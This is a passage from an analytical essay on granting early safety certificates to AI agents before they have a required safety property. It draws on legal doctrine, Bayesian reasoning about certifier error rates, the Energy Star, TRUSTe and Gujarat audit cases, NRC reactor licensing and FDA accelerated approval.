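The invoice company's lawyer might also argue that the March certificate does rest on a fact, though a future one, because the agent will have P in July.

A certificate's validity can coherently depend on a later event. If a woman buys a lottery ticket on Monday and her number comes up on Saturday, then she bought the winning ticket on Monday, though nobody could have known it. A scheme could likewise provide that an agent is certified from 1 March if it has the safety property P by 31 July. The March certificate would then have been valid all along if the agent gained P in time, and void otherwise. (Philosophers who think the future is open would object that in March there isn't yet any fact about July.) But a customer that has to decide in March whether to let the agent into its payment system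 can't use a status that nobody can establish until July. And even if the certificate turns out to have been valid, the agent still lacked P when it was paying invoices in April.

Lawyers deal with an uncertain future more simply, by writing it into a condition. A condition precedent is an event that must happen before a right or duty arises. The customer could sign today and agree to give the agent access once it passes its trials. A condition subsequent is an event that ends an existing right or duty. The customer could give the agent access today, with the contract ending that access if the agent hasn't passed by 31 July. Either way the company gets its signed contract, but only the condition subsequent lets the agent start work in March. Regulators have granted licences for reactors and medicines subject to conditions.

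The common law of property distinguishes two ways a right can end. If a landowner gives land to a school board "so long as it is used as a school", the board's ownership ends automatically when the school closes. If he gives it "on condition that it is used as a school", he gains a right to take it back, and the board owns the land until he uses that right. Conditional certificates can work either way. If the certificate lapses automatically, an agent that misses the July deadline is uncertified on 1 August even if the register still lists it, so the register is unreliable again, as it was under the safety rule. If the certifier has to withdraw the certificate, the register is reliable about who is certified, but a failed agent stays certified until the certifier acts.

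In both cases, the failure in July ends the status but does not cancel it retroactively, because the status depends on the undertaking and the signature, which happened in March.

Some legal acts take effect retroactively. If a manager signs a contract on 1 March without authority and the company adopts it on 1 April, courts will generally treat it as binding from 1 March. Lawyers call this ratification. A certification scheme could similarly let the certifier declare in July that a void March certificate was valid from the start. Every payment the agent made in April would then legally count as a payment by a certified agent. This could be unfair to third parties, whose existing rights courts usually protect from ratification. A supplier who had a good claim against the company in April might find in July that the company had acquired a defence.

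The scheme could go further and deem the agent safe from March onward, which would be a legal fiction. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller defined a fiction as either a statement made with knowledge that it is at least partly false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful, in articles from 1930 and 1931 that became the book *Legal Fictions* (1967). English courts once heard a claim about an imprisonment on Minorca by allowing the plaintiff to plead that the island was in London. The pleading deceived nobody, but it let judges who wanted to hear the case get past a rule about where the events had to have happened.

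Fuller thought that a fiction was completely safe only when people used it in full awareness that it was false. In the Minorca case, the judges and both parties had that awareness. Most readers of a safety certificate want one because they can't check the agent themselves. A rule that treats the agent as safe for signing a contract may do no harm between a company and a certifier who both know this is a fiction. But if the customer takes it as a factual report, it is no longer a fiction in any useful sense, and the customer has a false belief about where its money will go.

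### Certificates in name only

So far the scheme's rules have determined who is certified. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, thinks that rules alone aren't enough to make an institution, and defends a functional view in *Understanding Institutions* (2016). Guala and Hindriks (2020) give a short version in *Institutions and Functions*, where they quote a saying that traffic lights are regulations in Milan, suggestions in Rome and decoration in Naples. The rules are the same in all three cities, so something else must explain why people follow them in some cities and not others.

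Guala and Hindriks answer that an institution is a set of rules in equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by breaking the rules while everyone else keeps them. Take two drivers, Ann and Bob, who regularly meet at a crossroads. If Bob always gives way, Ann gets a payoff of 3 each time and he gets 2. With a traffic light that is red for each of them half the time, each gets 2.5 on average. Ann stops at red because Bob is going, and he goes because she stops. Guala and Hindriks then sort institutions into kinds by the problems they solve, so different marriage laws can all be marriage.

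The functional view makes a strong case against early certificates. Customers can't run 300,000 payments through every agent they consider. Certification solves this problem if customers buy only certified agents, developers make their agents safe in order to sell them, and certifiers pass only safe ones. Each group has a reason to do its part as long as the others do theirs. If certifiers start passing unfinished agents, customers who lose money will begin to test agents themselves or stop buying them. Certificates will then no longer help developers sell agents, so developers will have less reason to earn them. The rules, seals and register may all remain, but the scheme will no longer solve the customers' problem. On this view, solving that problem is what made it a certification scheme, so its certificates will be certificates in name only.

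According to the Roman historian Suetonius, Caligula made his horse Incitatus a priest and promised to make him a consul. Guala and Hindriks use this example to argue that the term "senator" can't apply to a horse, whatever the emperor decrees, and that a senate full of horses probably couldn't do much of what such assemblies do. Guala (2010), in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, rejects the idea that people can't be wrong about certain features of institutions, and argues that the idea fails even for money. A certifier, its accreditor and its customers could therefore all sincerely believe that they had a certification scheme when they didn't.

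A conferralist can grant nearly all of this and still hold that the certificates remain certificates. Even if no customer believes in them, they may still satisfy a clause in a contract or open a software gate. *Institutional Externalism* supports this reply by arguing that people's concerns help cause institutions to change or collapse, but that a status depends on documents that come from an accepted procedure. Ásta's account also allows for the loss of trust. Besides institutional properties, she recognises communal ones, which people confer through their attitudes and behaviour, as when a group lets its tall members talk more. Being certified is institutional and being trusted is communal, so an agent can lose one and keep the other.

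Guala could answer that a document that only grants entry is an entry permit, and that calling it a safety certificate is misleading. That seems a fair criticism of the name, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether the invoice agent was certified on 3 April, because the contract will refer to the certifier's register, not to a theory of what certificates are for. Guala and Hindriks also allow that the boundaries between kinds of institution are fuzzy, and that an institution can belong to a kind while solving only some of the problems typical of that kind.

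The functional view works less well for single certificates. Guala and Hindriks identify kinds of institution by what they do, and a certification scheme can keep doing its job after one bad decision. Suppose a respected certifier approves the invoice agent before it has the required safety property, but makes no other early approvals. Customers still trust the certifier, so they buy the agent and connect it to their bank accounts. The certificate guides their reliance as well as any other in the register, and will continue to until customers start losing money.

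## What a certificate tells its reader when it was granted early

Before any losses appear, a customer has to decide how far to trust the certificate. That decision depends less on whether the certificate is valid than on how likely the agent is to be safe and how much certification should change that estimate.

### How far a certificate should move an estimate

The revision depends on how often the certifier passes safe agents and how often it passes unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these two rates with the customer's earlier estimate:

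odds of safety after seeing the certificate = odds of safety before × P(certified if safe) ÷ P(certified if unsafe)

The odds are the probability that the agent is safe divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 60% chance of safety means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The higher the ratio of the two rates at the end, the more a customer learns from the certificate. For an early certificate, "safe" has to mean that the agent will have the safety property P on delivery.

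Suppose 100 companies apply for certificates, and 60 of their agents will turn out safe. Here is how three certifiers might treat them:

| What the certifier does | Safe agents certified | Unsafe agents certified | Ratio | Chance that a certified agent is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies every applicant | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 1 | 60% |
| Reviews training plans | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 1.5 | 69% |
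| Tests finished agents | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 9 | 93% |

The plan reviewer and the tester pass the same number of safe agents, but the plan reviewer also passes more unsafe ones. So a customer who picks from the plan reviewer's list gets an unsafe agent about 30% of the time, compared with about 7% for the tester's list.

More careful reviewing may not help the plan reviewer much. Suppose it never misreads a plan, and its ratio is 1.5 because 54 of the 60 companies that succeed wrote a sound plan and so did 24 of the 40 that fail. In March those 78 plans look alike. The reviewer could be stricter and pass only the kind of plan that successful companies write far more often than failing ones, if such a kind exists. But the ratio for a certificate is a weighted average of the ratios for the kinds of plan it covers, so it can't exceed the highest of those ratios. Other early evidence, such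 as the company's record or tests on an unfinished version, has the same limit. An early certificate is informative only to the extent that what exists in March predicts how the agent will behave in July.

How much a customer learns also depends on what she already knew. If she has read the training plan and can judge it as well as the plan reviewer can, the reviewer's certificate gives her no reason to change her estimate.

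Customers can also misjudge an agent's safety when a certifier mixes early and tested certificates in one register. If half of all applicants go through the plan review and half through the test, about 79% of the certified agents will be safe. A customer who sees only the word "certified" should therefore put the chance that an agent is safe at about 79%, which is too high for agents with early certificates and too low for tested ones. This benefits companies with early certificates at the expense of those that waited for the test.

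### Taking the applicant's word

In the table, the certifier passed 24 of 40 unsafe agents after reading their plans. That figure is invented, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has measured something similar by trying to get certificates for products that didn't exist.

Energy Star is a US government label for appliances and other goods that use less energy than comparable models. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four sham manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and sought the label for 20 invented products. The two agencies in charge certified 15, rejected two, and hadn't decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

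One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". An automated system approved it because its energy figures were plausible, and officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. Another was an air cleaner that the sham company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Reviewers did query a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any on their list, but they approved it after the investigators confirmed the figure by email.

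Outside verification worked when officials contacted the outside body, but the rules required it for only four of the 20 products. The two rejected products, a ventilating fan and a compact fluorescent bulb, were among the four, and officials followed up on both. When they asked the fan industry's testing institute about the fan, they learned that it had never tested one. The air cleaner was also among the four, but officials accepted the company's own assurance that it met the safety standard, even though the investigators had left the space for the laboratory's file number blank.

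Energy Star certified 15 of 20 non-existent products, a false certification rate of 75%. Even if it certified every efficient product, the ratio of true to false certification rates would be only about 1.3, so a certificate would raise a 60% estimate that a product was efficient to 67%. But this measures how well the programme caught liars, and most applicants may have been honest. An honest manufacturer with an inefficient fridge would have reported poor figures and presumably failed. GAO also didn't examine later controls, such as tests on goods already in the shops and complaints from competitors, so the label was probably more informative than a ratio of 1.3 would make it.

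The sham companies could also download the certification logos as soon as they became partners, although the programme's rules said that partners should first have a qualifying product. Genuine firms found the sham companies on the Energy Star website and asked to buy from them, and one wanted to place large recurring orders for a power adapter. The agencies were already planning to require independent laboratory tests in most categories. Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme was overhauling its certification after the investigation.

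The result applies fairly directly to any AI scheme that accepts a developer's own test results. A certifier can guard against false results by running its own tests on the agent or requesting records from an outside laboratory. The invoice company's case is harder because the company isn't lying and the check that caught the fan requires a finished product.

### Who applies for the certificate

The 60% in the example was the share of applicants whose agents would turn out safe. A customer is more likely to have an estimate for all the agents on the market, in which case it matters who applies. The ratio is then the product of two others. One compares how often the makers of safe and unsafe agents apply, and the other compares how often the certifier passes their applications. If the makers of unsafe agents are more likely to apply and the certifier passes nearly everyone, a certified agent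 is less likely to turn out safe than the average agent on the market.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that sold such seals, were more likely to be untrustworthy than websites without one. He looked up the ratings of about half a million of the most popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it found on virtual computers to check for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

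Trustworthy sites were less than half as likely as untrustworthy ones to have a seal, so the ratio in the formula is about 0.45. For the invoice agent, a certificate with that ratio would lower a 60% estimate to about 40%.

Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, to test whether sites with seals failed more often simply because they were complicated and had more that could go wrong. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

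A more serious limit is that SiteAdvisor didn't test for what TRUSTe certified. The TRUSTe programme mainly required sites to disclose how they collected and used personal data, and it had no rule against bundling spyware or sending hundreds of emails. Many sealed sites may have met every requirement and still behaved badly, so the study doesn't establish that TRUSTe misapplied its rules. It does show that visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, as Edelman thinks typical users did, were worse off for relying on it.

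TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something before being certified. Neither point disproves the findings. A certifier that failed 12% of its applicants at random would still have a ratio of 1 among those who applied, and a site can improve during certification and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

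BBBOnLine, a competitor that required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and looked at applicants in more detail, seemed to do better. Only three of its 287 sealed sites in the sample were untrustworthy. With so few untrustworthy sites, the difference could be chance, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate was in the opposite direction, though not significant either. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the privacy seal to new ones.

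If TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign, it is puzzling that websites kept paying for it, up to $7,999 a year. Edelman suggests that some users were naive and others learned slowly, judging the seal by the sites that had carried it in the past. The membership records fit this. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of which was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were. (He had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites hadn't changed.)

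TRUSTe also renewed seals without doing the annual reviews it had promised. The US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC (2015), alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of them between 2006 and 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said this was less than 10% of the reviews in that period. Visitors couldn't tell which seals hadn't been reviewed, and readers of any conditional certificate face the same risk if it relies on the certifier to check again later.

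Early AI certificates could attract the wrong applicants for a reason that didn't apply to website seals. A company that is confident of passing the July test loses only four months by waiting, but an early certificate may be the only one that a company expecting to fail can get. Suppose 30% of the companies whose agents will be safe apply early, and 60% of the others do. Applying early then has a ratio of 0.5. Combined with a plan review that has a ratio of 1.5, that gives 0.75, so a customer who was 60% confident that the agent would be safe should drop to about 53% on seeing the certificate. These percentages are made up, and confident companies may also apply early because they need the sale, as our invoice company does. But a certificate can count against the agent even when the plan review is informative about the applicants.

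### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a certifier that examines finished products may report what its client wants to hear. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and until 2015 each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test what would happen if factories no longer chose and paid their auditors.

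The old arrangement had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no auditor could serve a factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, and once both sides knew what the report would contain, neither had a reason to pay for sampling the air and water.

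The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more, from 35,000 up to 52,500 rupees.

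Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the factories under the old rules. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors there had reported 93% of factories within the legal limit and 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range.

Their figures for all pollutants make it possible to calculate the ratio for a report that a reading is within the limit:

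| | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | Ratio | Chance that a favourable report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 56% | 85% | 1.5 | 66% |
| New rules | 62% | 67% | 7 | 92% |

The calculation assumes that no auditor reported a compliant reading as over the limit. If some did, both ratios are too high. Auditors under the old rules visited factories that had already been built, yet their reports were about as informative as the imaginary plan review, so a certificate can be nearly worthless even when it isn't granted early.

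Selection of better auditors doesn't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations where the new rules applied. The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at those factories when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could take the higher fee and report as before, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. So the experiment supports the view that payment by the client causes false reports, but not that changing who pays would be enough to stop them.

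Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by under three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because they made truthful reports matter most to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity or water in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

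According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator made random assignment a general rule in 2015. 3ie (2019), which funded part of the research, adds that the approved reforms included a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors.

### Auditors of AI systems

Most outside audits of algorithms resemble Gujarat's old system, in which the audited company paid the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) places most of today's third-party audits in this category, which it ranks as more independent than a developer reviewing its own work but less independent than an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review on auditing whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be, and that more than 66%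 of the audits were concepts or proposals. A customer who wants to estimate the ratio for an AI certificate will seldom have the kind of data the colleges collected in Gujarat.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent auditors, public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. California's new law also regulates how its verifiers are paid. These measures are worth having, but Gujarat's experience with rotation and the threat of being struck off suggests that safeguards can fail as long as the client chooses and pays the auditor.

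Copying the Gujarat reform would be difficult, though. Random assignment works when many auditors can do the same job, and measuring sulphur dioxide in a chimney is fairly standard work. Few people can audit the most advanced AI models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding everyone with ties to the developers could leave too few. Duflo and colleagues themselves suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI auditor may also find it harder to tell whether a test result is right, because those tests have their own limits.

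Developers increasingly use AI models to check AI systems, which adds a source of error that changing the payment wouldn't remove. If the auditor uses the same model as the developer, both may miss the same faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a correlation between their misses. If the developer and the auditor each miss a given fault 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time. The developer will normally submit only agents in which it has found no fault, so the auditor sees only the faults that the developer missed, and it misses 55% of those instead of 10%. If the auditor passes every sound agent, its ratio falls from 10 to about 1.8.

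Early certificates would also need a different kind of repeat check. The engineering colleges could return to a chimney within days, but a second auditor who visited the invoice company in March could only reread the plan. The certifier's accuracy can't be measured until July, and then only over many certificates, because a single failure is compatible with a sound estimate of 69%. If 100 agents had early certificates from the plan reviewer in the first example, about 31 should fail. If 50 failed, the certificates would have had a ratio of about 0.67, and customers would have done better choosing at random from all the applicants. A scheme could hold back part of the certifier's fee until those results were in, much as the auditors in Gujarat didn't know what they had earned until the repeat readings were done.

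## Licences granted first and verified later in nuclear power and medicine

Two American regulators routinely grant approvals years before the supporting evidence exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors before they are built, but doesn't let the licence holder run them until the proof is available. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies start selling some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients. It also approves some changes to AI medical devices in advance.

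### A licence for a reactor that doesn't exist

ANS's *NRC okays fuel loading at new Vogtle unit* recounts that before 1989, a US nuclear plant needed a construction permit and then a separate operating licence. A company could finish an expensive plant and still need approval to run it. Under Part 52 of its regulations, the NRC can instead resolve most of the operating issues before construction and issue a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation.

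The applicant submits a safety analysis of the whole facility. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the analysis must be detailed enough for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety matter it has to resolve before issuing the licence. The NRC then lists in the licence the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out, and the criteria the results must meet. Meeting these criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, in line with the licence and the law.

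eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* sets out what happens as the plant nears completion:

1. At least 270 days before it plans to load fuel, the company tells the NRC the date.
2. At least 180 days before that date, the NRC publishes a notice. Anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to request a hearing.
3. To get a hearing, a challenger must make an initial case that the plant has missed or will miss one of the criteria, and that running it anyway would endanger the public.
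4. The NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria. Until then, the company may not operate it.

There is one exception. If the NRC grants a hearing, it must also decide whether the plant would be safe enough to run in the meantime, and if so it must allow that, so a reactor could be running while a challenge to one of its criteria was still undecided. Otherwise, proof is required before operation. The eCFR has the same ban on early operation in Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules.

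The NRC issues the licence before the plant exists, so it is claiming only that a plant of this design will be safe enough to run if it meets these criteria. Engineers can assess that claim from drawings and calculations, and it can be true even if nobody ever builds the plant.

### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

The NRC approved two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia in 2012. The original plan was to start them in 2016 and 2017 at a cost of $14 billion (Nuclear News, *Vogtle-3 fuel load has begun*, 2022). By May 2022 neither had run, and the estimated cost was $30.34 billion, according to Enerdata.

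The licence for the first of them, Vogtle 3, contained 398 inspections, tests and criteria. The operator told the NRC on 29 July 2022 that it had completed them all, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation*, and the NRC made its finding five days later. The NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022) explains that its staff relied mainly on the operator's notifications and on their own inspections of the work. So the NRC partly took the applicant's word, as Energy Star's officials did, but it also inspected the work. The operator began loading fuel that October.

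The NRC's *Template for 10 CFR 52.103(g) Finding* is a form with blanks. It states that the NRC finds the named plant meets its criteria, and it gives the date the finding takes effect. The finding is what Searle calls an assertive declaration, which both asserts a fact and changes something by being issued. It would therefore lift the ban on operating even if the inspectors had missed a faulty weld.

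The NRC also licensed two reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina in 2012, but the owners abandoned construction in 2017. For five years they had held a valid licence to run reactors that were never finished. The NRC was not wrong about safety, since its conditional claim was unaffected. Those paying for construction lost money, but no one was exposed to an unsafe reactor because the licence had never allowed anyone to switch one on.

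A certifier could copy this arrangement for the invoice agent. In March it would write down the acceptance test for the safety property P, such as 300,000 consecutive payments without a failure. It would then issue a certificate that did not allow the agent to access anyone's payment system until it passed the test. The company could show the certificate to its customer and its bank as evidence that the requirements were settled.

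It would be harder to know in March that the test was sufficient. The NRC assesses a design that the builder then has to follow, while four more months of training may produce an agent that fails in ways nobody thought to test for. The NRC's criteria expire once it has made the finding, and other rules govern later changes to the plant. Developers update agents much more often than owners change reactors, so a certifier would need rules for updates from the first day.

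### Drugs approved on a substitute measure

The FDA set up accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. Showing that a drug helps patients, for instance by extending their lives, can take years. Under accelerated approval, a company can start selling a drug once it has shown an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug has that benefit.

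The FDA's claim at this stage is an honest forecast, but the company already gets permission to sell the drug, which is the main power of a full approval. A member of an FDA advisory committee said in 2022 that people expect an approved drug to be both safe and effective. So they can easily mistake the forecast for a finding.

Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard checked how such forecasts turned out for cancer drugs in a 2024 study in JAMA, a medical journal. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports the results. Between 2013 and 2017 the FDA granted 46 accelerated approvals, counting each use of a drug separately, so every company had at least five years to run its trial. These were the outcomes:

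| Outcome | Share of the 46 approvals |
|---|---|
| Showed a clinical benefit | 43% |
| Converted to regular approval | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 22% |
| Trial still running, after a median of 6.3 years | 15% |

The last three rows add up to 100%, and the first overlaps with them. In whole numbers, 20 approvals showed a benefit and 29 became regular approvals, so the FDA converted at least nine without a shown benefit. Cliff points out that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then finds it harder to get further trials finished or remove the drug.

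Some of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as a benefit. Among all 48 conversions in the study, including those of later approvals, the FDA relied on longer survival in 40% and on a longer time before the cancer progressed in 44%. For most of the rest it relied on tumour shrinkage, the kind of measure that had justified the early approval. For less aggressive cancers, where later treatments also affect how long patients live, Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life instead of insisting on longer survival.

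In 62% of cases, the regular approval was also for a different use from the early one, most often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. This can benefit those patients, but the company may have confirmed a related property without testing the original forecast.

The case for early approval rests on what patients gain while the trials run. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated this gain for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 patients received drugs early under 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, and by the end of 2022 they had gained about 76,000 years of life. Three of the approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Another 41 produced none, and four appear to have shortened lives.

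Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American health economists commonly treat as good value. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life gained. Their main estimate counts no gain from drugs that lack survival data, so it may understate the value of some of them. Even so, if a regulator had made every company wait, patients would have lost most of the benefit of three very good drugs, and the regulator couldn't have known in advance which three.

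### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was on the market for twelve years without anyone confirming that it made babies healthier. It is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, describes the first trial, in which fewer women who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The researchers hadn't designed that trial to measure the babies' health, so the FDA required a second one. Witten, an FDA official, and Brennan (2019), in *Makena Withdrawal*, give most of the dates:

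- *November 2009.* The confirmatory trial begins.
- *February 2011.* The FDA grants accelerated approval.
- *March 2019.* The company announces that the trial found no significant effect.
- *October 2020.* The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawing the approval, and the company requests a hearing.
- *October 2022.* The hearing takes place.
- *April 2023.* The FDA withdraws the approval.

The second trial had 1,708 participants. Serious complications or death affected 5.4% of babies in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group, according to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). The drug also didn't reduce premature births, the substitute measure. Brennan reports that the company took in more than $1 billion from Makena while the trial was running.

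The approval slowed the trial. American women had little reason to enrol and risk getting a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the drug, so the researchers recruited mostly abroad, largely in Russia and Ukraine. This happened even though the trial had started before the approval. Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the hearing, then argued that the result was weak evidence about American patients, because the women in the trial had been at lower risk. The early approval had thus also given the company grounds for disputing the evidence.

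The drug centre argued that nobody could run another placebo trial in the United States until the FDA withdrew the drug. Covis cited a survey to argue the opposite, but the survey's questions to patients hadn't mentioned the chance of getting a placebo. One member of the advisory committee worried that women would also be reluctant to join a trial of a drug the FDA had just withdrawn.

The other four years of delay came after the result. The law allows the FDA to withdraw a drug that fails its confirmatory trial but doesn't require it to, so withdrawing Makena took a separate decision. In 2019 an advisory committee agreed unanimously that the trial hadn't confirmed a benefit, but it split 9 to 7 on withdrawal. At the 2022 hearing, panel members voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on the market, but several stressed that nobody had shown the drug to be useless, and one said they were back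 where they had been before anyone studied it.

The two sides disagreed about whether uncertainty should count for or against keeping a drug approved. The FDA held that a drug's approval must continue to be justified. Commissioner Robert Califf said in the FDA announcement that a drug without a favourable balance of benefit and risk should not have "the status of being FDA-approved".

The lung cancer drug Iressa is the best argument for giving a drug more time after its confirmatory trials fail. It failed its own, and the company took it off the market, but later trials found that it helped patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it again for them. Covis hoped that Makena would similarly prove to help women with high-risk pregnancies. The FDA's drug centre looked for a group of women who benefited in both Makena trials and didn't find one.

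Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, but the new law exempted cases already under way, including Makena's. HealthDay (2024) reports that the law gave the FDA more authority and a faster process for withdrawing drugs when companies don't meet their commitments. A lawyers' note on JD Supra took the length of the Makena case as a sign that even manufacturers without early confirmatory trials would probably still get a chance to propose solutions before losing their approval.

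### When an early grant is worth the risk

The Makena case suggests a simple rule for deciding whether to let people use something before the proof is in. Grant early if

p × b × T > (1 − p) × h × (T + L)

Here p is the chance that the property is real, b is the yearly benefit if it is, and h is the yearly harm if it isn't. T is the number of years until verification, and L is the number of further years before the regulator withdraws a failed product. An early grant gives people the benefit T years sooner if the property is real, but exposes them to the harm for T + L years if it isn't.

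Suppose p is 0.5, b is 1, h is 0.6 and T is 5 years. The delay in withdrawal then decides the matter:

| Delay in withdrawal (L) | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Better choice | Lowest p that justifies granting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 | Grant | 38% |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 2.1 | Grant | 46% |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 3.0 | Wait | 55% |

The break-even point is a delay of three years and four months. Makena's delay was about four years, although its trial also took more than five years. A regulator that can't withdraw approvals quickly should therefore ask for more evidence at the start than one that can.

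Approving a drug for fewer patients doesn't help by itself. If the regulator restricts it to half the patients, the benefit and the harm both halve, so whichever was larger remains larger. A narrower approval is better only if the drug is more likely to work for the remaining patients, or if they have more to gain or less to lose. People with a fatal illness and no other treatment often have less to lose, which is why accelerated approval makes most sense for them.

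The rule treats T as fixed, but the Makena case suggests that granting early can lengthen it. Suppose verification would take five years if the regulator waited, but eight if it granted early, because patients no longer want to join the trial. With a two-year delay in withdrawal, the expected benefit is still 2.5, because waiting would have withheld the treatment for only five years, but the expected harm now runs for ten years and comes to 3.0. Slowing the trial by three years adds as much expected harm as delaying withdrawal by three more years.

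T can also differ between good and bad products. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival got full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Patients therefore have early access to the best drugs for less time than to the doubtful ones, which makes early approval look better than it is.

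AACR's figures allow a rough check. Over Liu and colleagues' study period, the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, and the time from approval to withdrawal, which is T + L, fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. With the same invented values for p, b and h, the expected benefit of early approval rises from 0.8 to 1.8 and the expected harm falls from about 3.0 to 1.1, so the benefit now exceeds the harm. The improvement is probably smaller, because if the figures group drugs by year of approval, the slowest withdrawals of recently approved drugs haven't happened yet.

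For an untested reactor, h could be enormous. If h is a hundred times b, p must exceed 99%, even when the regulator can shut the plant down the moment a test fails. A yearly average also hides the fact that one accident may do most of the harm, which withdrawing the licence afterwards wouldn't undo. The NRC avoids this calculation by granting the licence without permission to operate. The licence is still valuable to the builder because it establishes what the builder has to prove before it spends the money.

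The rule also assumes that the property, if real, is there from the start, as it is with a drug. Makena either worked in 2011 or it didn't, and the trial could only reveal which. But the invoice agent doesn't have P in March, so letting it pay invoices during training gives the customer none of the benefit of P, however high the chance of success in July. For a property that doesn't exist yet, only the nuclear arrangement makes sense, which grants the certificate now but withholds access.

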